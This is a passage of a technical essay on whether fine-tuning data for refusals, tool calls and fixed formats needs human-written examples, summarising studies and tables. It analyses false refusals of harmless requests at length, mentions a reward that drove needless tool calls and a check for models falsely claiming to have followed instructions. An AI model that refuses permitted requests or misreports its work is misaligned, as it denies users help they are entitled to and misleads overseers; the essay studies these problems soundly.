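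Some of the human examples should be held out of training for the test set, and people should write these without seeing a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4's average F1 on a subjective labelling task was only 0.47 against labels that people had chosen unaided, but significantly higher against labels from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. The test set also needs to be fairly large. With 125 examples, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and with 500 it is still more than 4. A developer with only 250 human-written answers may therefore have enough to teach the student a format, but too few to measure reliably whether the training worked.

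## Do refusals need human-written examples?

Refusals usually come first on lists of examples that humans should write, mainly because a student model that copies a teacher's refusals also adopts the teacher's policy on which requests to decline, and that policy may differ from the developer's.

Teachers differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests, an error researchers call false refusal. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 29 models about 1,100 requests that sound harmful but that human annotators considered safe to answer with suitable context. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5 per cent of them, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered fewer than half. Size made no consistent difference. Llama 3.2 1B answered 78.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B only 56.3. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but with a gap this wide, two students trained on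 different teachers' answers to the same prompts could learn to refuse very different requests.

A second argument for human-written examples is that a teacher tends to turn down many different requests with the same few phrases. Over hundreds of examples, the student may come to associate those phrases with words in the requests, such as "kill" or "shoot", rather than with what the user wants. Human writers would presumably vary their wording more, though contractors following a style guide might not.

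In 2023, some developers who trained models on chat logs scraped from ChatGPT deleted every answer that contained "As an AI language model". This removed many of the teacher's canned refusals and disclaimers, but left the student with fewer examples of refusing harmful requests. The phrase has been hard to get rid of. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes an answer about scoring a football goal in which the model begins by explaining that, as an AI language model, it has no physical abilities.

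### A stock phrase at the start of every refusal

Kim and Kim also ran the most direct test of the argument about wording. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and 256 refusals from an existing safety dataset. About 89 per cent of the answers in that dataset open with a refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and then give a reason. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rewrite the 256 refusals in several forms, and kept the requests the same.

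They then tested the students on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct). The table gives the share of each set that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Form of the 256 refusals | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
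| Reason, then refusal phrase | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the refusal phrase and keeping only the reason had a large effect. When someone asked how to blow up a balloon, the student trained with the phrase apologised and declined, while the student trained on reasons alone gave instructions. It helped further when the reason named the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

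The row for "Thank you for asking!" is the most revealing because the phrase is not itself a refusal, yet the student did only slightly better with it than with an apology. Only the safety answers began with the phrase, so it separated them from ordinary answers as clearly as an apology did. When every refusal starts the same way, a student can lower its loss by using alarming words in a request to decide, at the first token, whether the request belongs to the harmful group. Starting refusals with their reasons makes the first words depend on what the request is about, so the student has to learn more about its meaning.

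Kim and Kim found signs of this by blanking out one token of a request at a time and measuring the effect on the student's first word. They inspected 79 harmless XSTest prompts by hand. The student trained on reasons alone relied on meaningful parts of the request in 78 of them. The student trained with the phrase did so in 7, and in 48 it relied on a risky-sounding word.

They also tried to attach the phrase to particular words. For each of five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot), they trained a student on refusals that opened with the phrase only if the request contained that word. Each student answered fewer harmless requests containing its own word. The "shoot" student answered 72 per cent of harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88 per cent for a student that never saw the phrase. But each word had only 50 questions, and the drop for "kill" was three answers. Most of the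 largest drop, from 60 to 36 per cent for "money", was not specific to that word, since the other four students fell to 42 per cent on the same questions.

The ranking of the main conditions was the same for all four base models, for related models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and for safety sets of up to 2,048 examples. Reasons shortened to one sentence worked about as well as full ones, so the gain doesn't come from longer answers.

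The loss of safety seems small, but its size is uncertain. Mistral 7B answered none of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training with the phrase, 6 per cent after training on reasons, and 8 per cent after training on reasons that named the request. When GPT-5.1 graded the answers instead of Llama 3.3 70B, the last two figures fell to 0 and 1 per cent. On four tests that included jailbreaks, training on reasons alone was no worse than training with the phrase.

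A model wrote the better refusals. The 15 alternative phrases that people contributed raised Llama's score on XSTest from 39 to 55 per cent, while having a model delete the original phrase raised it to 71 per cent. A developer can therefore fix the problem in a teacher's refusals with an automatic edit, and a person who writes refusals that start with a polite apology could recreate it.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

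A short calculation shows why refusals spill over to harmless requests at all. Suppose that one training step of size $\eta$ raises the probability of a refusal $r$ to a harmful request $x$. To a first approximation, the effect on another request $x'$ is

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid x') \approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

Each gradient describes the parameter change that would make the model more likely to refuse that request. If the two gradients point in similar directions, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related quantity for the first token of the answer. The similarity between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them was high, and ordinary SFT hardly changed it.

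The obvious remedy for a model that refuses harmless requests is to train it on answers to them as well. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally. A model trained only on refusals refused every one of these harmless versions. They then trained models on the refusals together with either 248 matched harmless examples or about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca.

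Zhang and colleagues generated their look-alike requests with a contest between models. One model tried to write requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and another judged whether they were harmless. They kept a request only if at least one of several other models refused it. They added 1,300 of these requests, with model-written answers, to 12,000 ordinary examples.

Lu and colleagues instead added a stage before SFT to push apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. This stage used 500 harmful requests and the 250 human-written harmless requests in XSTest, without any answers. They then ran SFT on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o.

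In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a policy under which the model should refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They generated pairs of requests, one to refuse and one to answer, and added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to the training data, with answers from the student's own starting model.

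The table compares each method with a similar student trained without it. Each row uses different tests, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study and student | Method | False refusals | Failures on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 248 matched examples instead of 22,000 generic ones | 96% → 56% | 0% → 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Added look-alike requests | 55% → 35% | 5.3% → 4.4% |
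| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Separated the representations first | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Added harmless halves of pairs | 33% → 4% | 8% → 12% |

The first comparison probably overstates the benefit of matching, because Xue's student trained on generic examples was unusually bad. It also refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems. Lu's baseline students, trained on a similar amount of Alpaca data, answered 66 to 79 per cent of XSTest prompts. Xue and colleagues write that matched data brought refusals below the original model's level, but in their main results for Llama and Qwen, no refusal rate fell below its starting level.

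A second test gives stronger evidence for matching. When GPT-4o dropped details from the harmless requests, so that they resembled the harmful ones less, refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21 per cent to between 55 and 60. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 8 per cent to about 4. The harmless requests most similar to harmful ones therefore did most to prevent false refusals, but they also made the model a little easier to misuse.

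Zhang's scoring is generous because it counts a cautious partial answer as a success for harmless and harmful requests alike, so a model that always gave one would score 100 per cent on both. The training answers take this form. They identify a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answer the safe one, warn about the other and end with a note of caution. On the FalseReject test, Llama 3 8B's success rate rose from 57 to 99 per cent, a much larger gain than on the independent test in the table. Some of that gain may come from learning the form of the answers, which would itself be a habit inherited from the teacher.

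Lu's method had side effects. The Llama student won only 46 per cent of comparisons against the baseline, as judged by another model, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 45 to 39 per cent. Simply adding the hand-written XSTest requests, with helpful answers, to the SFT data did not reliably reduce false refusals. On OR-Bench, a large test of false refusals, the share answered rose from 34 to 53 per cent for one model, stayed at 59 for another and fell from 72 to 69 for the third.

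The trade-off in the last row is more worthwhile when fewer of the requests are manipulative. Suppose that 1,000 people ask something close to the political boundary, and 50 of them want manipulation. At the measured rates, the method reduces false refusals from about 313 to 40 and raises the number of manipulative requests that the model doesn't refuse from about 4 to 6. If half of the requests were manipulative, it would prevent about 144 false refusals, but the model would fail to refuse about 21 more manipulative requests. Someone has to decide how to weigh these errors, but they can do that without writing the answers.

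### Refusals from the student's own model

The refusals in the political experiment also came from the student's starting model. López-Ávila and colleagues sent Qwen3-8B harmful requests with an added instruction to refuse, and kept an answer only if a separate classifier confirmed that it was a refusal. A single attempt failed for 8,009 requests, or 19.9 per cent. Discarding these would have left a gap in the training data, probably among the hardest requests. Retrying with increasingly strong instructions left only 79 requests without a refusal, few enough for people to write the refusals by hand.

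Although these refusals covered harmful requests well, training on them alone made the model refuse many harmless ones too. It refused 84.8 per cent of harmful political requests, up from 9.5 per cent before training, and its unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. But it also refused 74 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2 per cent. More refusals would not have solved this, whoever wrote them, because the model also needed examples of requests it should answer.

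To supply these, the researchers first added 5,000 general examples with answers from an outside dataset. They then replaced the answers with the model's own, keeping almost all the prompts the same. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent in one comparison and from 25.2 to 4.4 per cent in another, while unsafe answers rose modestly. But the new answers had passed a check that the outside ones had not, so the change of author may not explain the whole improvement. It's also hard to say what the result implies for human-written answers, because although they would come from outside the model too, the outside answers in this experiment were written by a model.

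Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, managed without written refusals altogether. They compared a model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a steering vector for refusing. Adding it at one layer produces a copy of the model that refuses everything, including harmless requests. This copy serves as the teacher in on-policy distillation. The student answers 100 harmful requests in its own words, and at each token the training loss compares the student's probabilities $p_s$ with the teacher's $p_t$:

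$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

The sum covers only the set $S$ of 50 tokens that the steering vector most consistently makes more likely. Leaving most of the vocabulary out of the loss helps protect the model's other abilities.

The choice of tokens is consistent with Kim and Kim's results. When they looked only at the first token of the teacher's refusals, they mostly found words like "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they looked at the first seven tokens, the top words included "illegal" and "unethical", which belong to the reason for refusing rather than the stock opening.

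The average success rate of harmful requests across seven tests fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent for Llama 3 8B. General abilities stayed almost the same. The main results don't test for false refusals, which is a serious omission for a method whose teacher refuses everything. The method also requires a model that can already refuse. It strengthens the refusal policy the model learned in earlier training, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a different policy.

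### Policies written by people, refusals written by models

People can set a policy without writing every answer that follows it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and revises it. SFT then trains a model on the revised answers. One aim was an assistant that explains its objections instead of evading the request, which is close to the form of refusal that Kim and Kim found worked best.

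OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment, the 2024 method it used for its o-series reasoning models, needed no human-written reasoning or answers. In this method, a model reasons about a written safety policy before it answers. A student model then trains on the reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on a smaller scale. They gave the answering model the name and definition of a safety category and told it how to structure its response. They recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a comparable model, although Claude fully answered fewer than half of their test requests without these instructions. A teacher's default policy evidently doesn't limit what it can write when instructed. This weakens the argument that developers need human-written refusals because the teacher's policy is wrong.

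Written policies are also easier to change than human-written examples. If a developer decides that its assistant should discuss lock-picking, a model can regenerate the affected answers from the new rule, while people would have to rewrite human-written answers themselves.

But a model can misread a rule, and it may repeat the mistake in thousands of answers. An automatic check catches this only if the checker can apply the policy correctly. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the election category in LlamaGuard 3, a widely used safety classifier, covers false claims about how elections work but not targeted persuasion. They therefore couldn't use it to check whether a model was following their political policy. People need to read a sample of the answers, particularly those near the policy's boundary.

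A written policy also doesn't guarantee few false refusals. On the FalseReject test, OpenAI's o1 fully answered a smaller share of requests than the average model without built-in reasoning. o1 may have applied its rules too broadly, or OpenAI's policy may have been stricter than the annotators' judgment. A false-refusal rate depends on whose policy is used to decide which requests are harmless.

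It is difficult to learn much more from released models. Kim and Kim tested the official chat versions of the models they had fine-tuned and found very different refusal behaviour. Mistral's version answered about 70 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark. They could not trace the differences to human or synthetic data because the companies had not disclosed their safety datasets or training methods.

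### A fair comparison

None of these experiments compares human-written and model-written refusals of the same requests under the same policy. The experiment with 15 hand-written phrases comes closest, but it tests the effect of variety, and a model could have written the phrases too. Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment doesn't answer the question either, because Dolly has no category for refusals.

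A fair comparison would give people and a model the same written policy and the same requests, including pairs that fall on either side of the policy's boundary. Both would also have to write refusals in the same form. In Kim and Kim's experiment, changing only the form of the refusal moved the XSTest score by 41 points, so if people gave reasons while the model opened with apologies, the comparison would be little help in deciding who should write refusals. For the same reason, the two sets should contain the same number of harmless requests with full answers.

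The test would have to measure both kinds of error, with people grading at least some of the answers. Kim and Kim had three automatic judges and a group of graduate students grade the same student model's answers to XSTest. The graduate students counted 74 per cent as real answers, while the automatic judges' figures ranged from 71 to 81 per cent. The judges differed mainly in how they treated answers that seemed helpful but withheld what the user had asked for. XSTest alone would be too small, since two equally good models that each answer about 70 per cent of its 250 harmless prompts could differ by 8 points by chance.

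## Do tool calls and exact formats need human-written examples?

Someone has to judge whether a refusal was right, but a program called a verifier can check much of a tool call or fixed format by parsing or running it. This costs almost nothing per example and always catches a missing bracket, so the argument for human-written examples is weaker here than it first appears. But a verifier usually can't check whether the user wanted the call at all, which is also where synthetic tool data has failed most clearly.

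### The steps of a tool call

Before a conversation starts, the developer gives the model a schema for each tool, which states the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. A restaurant's assistant might have a tool called `book_table`, which needs a date, a time on the 24-hour clock and a number of people. A user writes "Table for four this Friday at eight, please". The model first decides whether it needs a tool, and which one. Then it fills in the arguments and writes the call:

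`{"name": "book_table", "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-09", "time": "20:00", "people": 4}}`

This is JSON, a text format for structured data that most software can read. A program outside the model parses the call, runs it and adds the result, such as a confirmation or a message that the restaurant is full, to the conversation. The model reads the result, then calls another tool or answers the user.

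A training example contains all of these steps, but the student should learn to write only its own part. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes masking the tools' results in its 30,395 demonstrations, just as trainers usually mask the prompt. The model can still read the masked results, but they add nothing to the loss. If a developer forgot to mask them, the student would learn to write confirmations itself, without booking anything.

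A teacher's habits can do damage at each step. For instance, teachers differ widely in how readily they call a tool. *ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces results from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. When no available tool suited the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly called none in only 35.8 per cent of cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for one setup of GPT-4o. When a tool was relevant, that GPT-4o setup called one in only 53.7 per cent of cases, compared with 97.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. (The scores for relevant tools are all multiples of 1/41, so that part of the test apparently had just 41 cases.) These models are old now, but students of two such teachers could easily learn opposite faults.

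Invented arguments are harder to spot because the call can still match the schema and succeed. If a user asks to book a table on Friday without saying how many people are coming, a teacher model that tends to fill in every field may enter a party size of two.

A student can also copy its teacher's tool-call syntax. Meta documents a special tag that Llama 3.1 uses for tool calls, and other models have their own notation. A student that learned its teacher's notation may choose the right tool and arguments, but if its own software expects a different notation, it may treat the call as ordinary text. Teachers also make plain mistakes. *PACT* (2026) describes removing teacher examples with invalid tool names, malformed turns, and tool results that wrongly contained tool-call tags.

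A habit that is harmless in chat can break a tool call. If the student opens with "Certainly! Here's your booking:" and the receiving program needs JSON from the first character, the program rejects the whole output. The same happens if the student wraps the JSON in code fences, the rows of backticks that format code in a chat window.

### How small error rates add up

If a share $f$ of a model's calls fails to parse, and failures are independent, then all $n$ calls in a task parse with probability $(1-f)^n$. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, all the calls parse in about 74 per cent of ten-call tasks and 40 per cent of thirty-call tasks. To get through ten calls 95 per cent of the time, the model can fail on only about one call in 200.

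Many systems return an error message and let the model try again. If the second attempt also fails 3 per cent of the time, independently of the first, only 0.09 per cent of calls fail twice, and ten calls all succeed 99 per cent of the time. But a habit can make both attempts fail, because a student that always puts code fences around one tool's arguments may well do so again on the second attempt.

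Confirming a low failure rate takes many tests but no human-written answers. If 600 test calls all parse, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.5 per cent.

Once a developer knows about prefaces and code fences, a few lines of code can strip them from the training data or the student's output. Some software also prevents the model from choosing any token that would make the JSON invalid, which guarantees the form of the call but not its content. Unlike a phrase filter, a parser doesn't need a list of the teacher's habits, because it rejects any output it can't read.

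### People and models in Llama 3's tool data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, says that Meta relied on human annotations and preferences to teach the models to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a mathematical engine. However, Meta first had earlier versions of Llama 3 generate synthetic examples, each with a request that needed a tool, the calls, and an answer based on the results. It discarded around 30 per cent of the single-step examples because the calls wouldn't run or had formatting problems. It fine-tuned the model on this synthetic data before the annotators started, so that they would have less to correct.

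The annotators then worked through conversations one message at a time. They compared two candidate messages from the model and chose the better one, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from that message. Annotators could not rank or change the tools' results. They began with single requests and moved on to longer dialogues, then to data analysis and tasks that needed several tool calls.

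Little of this data is human-written in the strict sense, because the annotators worked from a model's drafts. The report doesn't give a human share for tool use either, but it does show where Meta thought people were most useful: multi-turn conversations, tasks with more than three steps, and cases where a tool returned an unsatisfactory result. Models produced the routine calls. Lambert describes a similar division by difficulty for human and AI feedback.

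To discourage needless tool calls, Meta added easy questions from existing mathematics and question-answering datasets, with answers that didn't use the available tools. This is similar to reducing false refusals with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

To train Llama 3 to use tools it had never seen, Meta extracted real function calls and their definitions from the Stack, a large collection of public code, and had the model write a request to fit each call. Programmers presumably wrote most of those calls, but for their own purposes, not as training examples. Ma and colleagues did the reverse for ordinary instructions, using requests written by people and answers written by a model.

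### Replacing the annotator with a program

The main alternative to human-written examples is to have a model write the calls and a program check them. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,673 working tools, mostly web services. A teacher model wrote each request together with the calls that would answer it. Each example then had to pass three checks. A program confirmed that the JSON parsed and used only real functions and arguments, another program ran the calls, and a second model judged whether the results matched the request.

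Each of four teachers was supposed to write 40,000 examples. The table gives the share that failed at each stage.

| Teacher | Wrong format | Failed when run | Didn't match the request | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 10.8% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 34.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.3% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 38.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.2% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 84.1% |

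(The published counts for Mixtral 8x7B fall 1,000 short of 40,000.)

The 3 per cent in the earlier calculation is well within the range of format failure rates for real teachers, though these rates cover the whole record and not just the call. Format failures are all easy to delete. The last check, by the judge, matters more for whether human-written examples are needed. Among calls that ran without an error, the judge rejected between 6 and 34 per cent, depending on the teacher. A developer who checked only that the calls ran would have trained on all of these rejected calls.

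In the APIGen experiments, Liu and colleagues tested their checks by putting the rejected examples back into the training data. Performance fell, and it fell further for a student with about 1 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion. With the checks in place, the larger student came sixth on the Berkeley leaderboard, ahead of several versions of GPT-4. It scored 85.7 per cent, up from 40.4 per cent for its base model. Some of that gain probably came from learning the expected format, but the result shows that a small model can learn single calls very well from verified synthetic data.

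ToolACE checks its tool calls without running them. Most of its 26,507 tools are invented, so there is often no real service to call. A rule-based program checks that the tool is on the list, that the call includes every required argument and that each value has the right pattern. Separate models then check for argument values that appear nowhere in the conversation, answers that don't complete the task, and simulated results that don't fit the tool's description. Human experts oversee the checks. Liu and colleagues compared unverified data, data that had passed only the rules, and data that had passed both the rules and the models. Each stage of checking improved the student's overall accuracy, even though it left fewer examples.

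Their results also suggest that a model can learn when to call a tool without human demonstrations. The pipeline's generated data includes conversations in which the assistant uses no tool, and the 8-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 85.4 per cent when a tool was relevant and 83.8 per cent when none was. Training on a wider variety of tools, with the number of examples held at about 30,000, particularly helped with recognising whether any tool fitted the request. The student did best when it had to get a single call right and worst on multi-turn tasks, where it scored only 14.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

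### More recent pipelines

Later developers tried generating whole conversations. For Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI took more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub and generated over 20,000 more. Models simulated users with different ways of talking, and a simulator returned tool results that included partial failures and edge cases. A judge model kept only the conversations that met a written list of criteria. For programming tasks, the company also ran the code, because a simulation can be wrong about what code does. People contributed to Kimi K2's wider instruction data, but the company didn't say how much of the tool data they wrote.

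*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully automated pipeline, which its developers built because real examples were scarce. Given only the name of a field, such as flight booking, the pipeline builds a working environment with tools. A graph records which tools need another tool's output as input, and each task is a path through that graph. Every step on the path uses a real tool, so the examples can't contain calls to nonexistent tools, which APIGen has to detect and delete.

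To keep tasks close to real work, *K2-Horizon* also draws on O\*NET, an American database of occupations. *Agent-R²* (2026) does the same, and adds workflows and files from the public web. Claude Opus 4.5 then solves each task, and the developers record every tool it uses. The tasks are based on people's work, but the recorded behaviour is Claude's, so a student trained on these records might pick up Claude's working habits, such as how many files it opens before it starts editing.

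*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a vendor's account of its own model, describes a way to avoid much of this by using the student as its own teacher. One copy of the model is given an expert's demonstration and solves the task in its own words, and the student then trains on that solution without the demonstration. The developers first strip the demonstration of anything the model could copy, leaving only the strategy and the order of the calls. They also discard solutions that took the answer from the demonstration instead of using the tools. The student would still learn the expert's strategy, but most of the wording would be its own.

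Other developers generate data for cases that models get wrong. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a preliminary model to find decisions that tend to fail, then adds similar cases with corrected actions. *SENTINEL* (2026), which describes large-scale human annotation of tool use as costly, generates new tasks from the current model's failures. Neither method asks people to write demonstrations, but both fill only the gaps that cause a measurable failure.

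None of these 2026 accounts reports what share of its tool data was human-written. Older synthetic datasets are also still in use. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares training methods on data from APIGen, ToolACE and a third public collection, so any gaps in those datasets can still pass to new student models.

### Calls that run but shouldn't have happened

Suppose the restaurant's customer asks "Are you usually busy on Fridays?" and the assistant books a table. The JSON parses and the booking goes through, so this example would pass a check of syntax and execution. It might also pass a rule that compares the arguments with the schema. The specification can also be wrong. If the schema asks for a date without giving the order of day and month, "03/04/2026" is a valid argument for both 3 April and 4 March.

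A judge model may catch some of these errors, as one did in APIGen, but a judge related to the teacher may miss the same errors the teacher does.

Many pipelines make the problem worse by choosing the tool calls first and then having a model write a request that needs them. This is convenient because the right answer is known in advance, but the request tends to mention every detail the calls require. Real customers leave things out, change their minds and assume the assistant remembers what they said earlier.

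Three papers from 2026 measured what happens when this realism is missing. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), the researchers normally hid parts of the call sequence when generating the request, so that the student had to work out some calls itself. Removing this step lowered performance by 4 per cent, and leaving out back-translation, which ties the request to the finished calls, lowered it by 3 per cent. A judge model had filtered the 2,000 training examples in every version, so filtering didn't make up for the unrealistic requests. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found that synthetic tool data brought a negligible benefit when requests spelled everything out and there was no user to question.

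The third paper, *FinToolSyn* (2026), is about financial tools and compares two simplified versions of its method, labelled "reverse" and "static". On requests that needed a call, their average scores were close, at 64.0 and 65.8. On requests that needed a follow-up question, the static version scored 48.1 and the reverse version scored zero. "Reverse" presumably means starting from the tools and writing requests to fit, since the paper promotes the opposite, "forward" synthesis. That would explain the zero, because a request written around a complete call leaves nothing to ask about. This is the same failure as the missing clarifying questions discussed earlier. A developer who tested only the calls would have missed it, because those scores differed by less than two points.

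However, the remedies in all three papers were synthetic too. Their results show that tool data needs requests with gaps and ambiguities, but not that people have to write them. Another source would be logs of real requests, if the users have agreed to their use.

Verification can also create a gap by filtering out hard tasks. *PACT* keeps a teacher's record only if the final answer or last tool result matches a reference answer. Suppose 80 per cent of tasks are easy and the teacher solves 90 per cent of those, but only 20 per cent of the hard ones. Hard tasks then fall from 20 per cent of the original set to about 5 per cent of the records kept. *GOAT* (2025) criticises earlier methods for a similar bias towards easy cases that models could already solve. *PACT* reduces the loss by trying a second teacher on the tasks where the first produced no verified record. This is one case where a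 second teacher can clearly fill some of the first one's gaps.

### Can a program tell whether a call was needed?

For questions with known answers, a program can sometimes test whether a tool call was necessary by running the model without the tool and checking whether the answer is still right. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses these results, without a separate teacher, to decide which training examples should show a direct answer and which should show a call. The student was a small Qwen model, and the test had 2,250 tasks.

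| Method | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89.2% | 0.94 |
| SFT on 900 examples | 91.3% | 0.95 |
| SFT on 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 1.00 |
| Probe, at a threshold of 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning didn't reduce the number of tool calls, even with examples chosen for that purpose. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, cut them by more than a third and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. A different training objective might do better, according to the paper. Still, human-written examples of the same kind could easily have failed too, because the model apparently had the information it needed and training didn't teach it to act on that information.

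A poorly chosen check can even amplify the habit, as a reward did with OpenAI's goblins. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) studies models that use tools on images. When reinforcement learning rewarded calls only for having a suitable goal, image searches rose towards four per task and the reward for correct answers collapsed. When the reward also depended on the information a call returned, searches stayed near 0.5 per task. Use of a zoom tool settled at the same level under both rewards, so the better reward removed wasteful searches without discouraging calls in general.

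### Formats that a program can check

Fixed formats are easier to handle than tool calls. IFEval, a test that Google researchers published in 2023, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "use at least 300 words", "do not use any commas" or "put the whole answer in JSON". There are 25 kinds of instruction, and many prompts combine two or three. If a model follows each instruction 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all three instructions in a prompt about 73 per cent of the time.

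IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts answers that pass after the scorer removes the first line, the last line or some of the formatting, partly to allow for openings like "Sure, here it is". That is reasonable for a chat assistant, but the strict score is better for output that goes straight to another program, because there the extra text causes failures that the loose score hides.

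The same kind of program can select training data. A teacher writes several answers to each prompt, and the program keeps one that passes. If a single answer passes with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent answers passes is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With $s = 0.3$, the chance of getting at least one correct example in eight attempts is about 94 per cent. A teacher that usually gets a format wrong can therefore supply a nearly complete set of correct examples. If it never gets the format right, the developer needs another source, and a few human-written examples in the teacher's prompt may be enough for it to start producing correct ones.

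Tülu 3, the open collection from 2024, used GPT-4o to write requests with checkable constraints from the point of view of many invented people. A later stage of training rewarded the model only when a program confirmed that its answer met the constraints. Several of the Tülu 3 researchers then built a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new constraints, because models that had learned IFEval's constraints often did much worse on unfamiliar ones. A verifier checks only the rules that someone has programmed, so training on a fixed set of rules can leave a model weak at following others.

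Programs also can't check whether an answer that meets a constraint is any good. An essay can reach 300 words by repetition, and a list can have the required three bullet points with nothing in them. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI combined programs with judge models and added a check for answers in which the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Experts also wrote some of the complicated prompts and grading criteria. For Llama 3, Meta had annotators write system prompts that set the length, format and tone of the answers, then talk to the model to see whether it kept to them over a whole conversation. In both projects, people mainly decided what to ask for and how to judge the answers.

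### Where human effort would be most useful

No published experiment seems to have varied the human share of tool or format data while keeping the requests and checks the same. In a related comparison in *ToolWeave* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.75 per cent after training on data built around invented tools and 37.38 per cent after training on data built around real ones. *ToolWeave* suggests that real tools often don't make clear which output belongs in which input, so the examples are messier. The difference is small, and the comparison is between kinds of tool, not between human-written and model-written calls, but it does suggest that real-world material isn't automatically better for training.

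To test the advice, researchers would have to give people and a model the same schemas and requests, then run both sets of answers through the same verifier. People also mistype argument names and forget brackets, so checking only the model's answers would be unfair to them. The researchers would also have to score needless calls, invented arguments and follow-up questions separately from syntax, because overall accuracy can hide a score of zero in one category, as *FinToolSyn* shows.

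Until someone runs that experiment, it makes sense to spend human effort on what programs can't check. For each of 500 real requests, people could mark whether the right next step is to call a particular tool, ask a question or answer directly, and note any details the user left out. This is much quicker than writing whole demonstrations, and the annotators don't need to know JSON. A teacher would then write several responses to each request, and a program would keep one that took the marked step, invented none of the missing details and passed the other checks. The human share of the resulting data would be zero if measured by the number of human-written answers, even though people had made every decision about when to use a tool.

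## When does human-written data make the student worse?

Even correct, carefully written human answers can lower a student's scores. The risk is greatest on tasks that take many reasoning steps, where a new writing style can disrupt how a model works through a problem. Human-written data also has more ordinary faults, and some of the data developers buy as human-written comes from a chatbot.

### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

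Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets covering mathematics, coding and common sense. The answers were either the datasets' own human-written ones or new ones from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For three of the tasks, the table gives Mistral's accuracy after training on that task.

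| Task | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| MATH (algebra) | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
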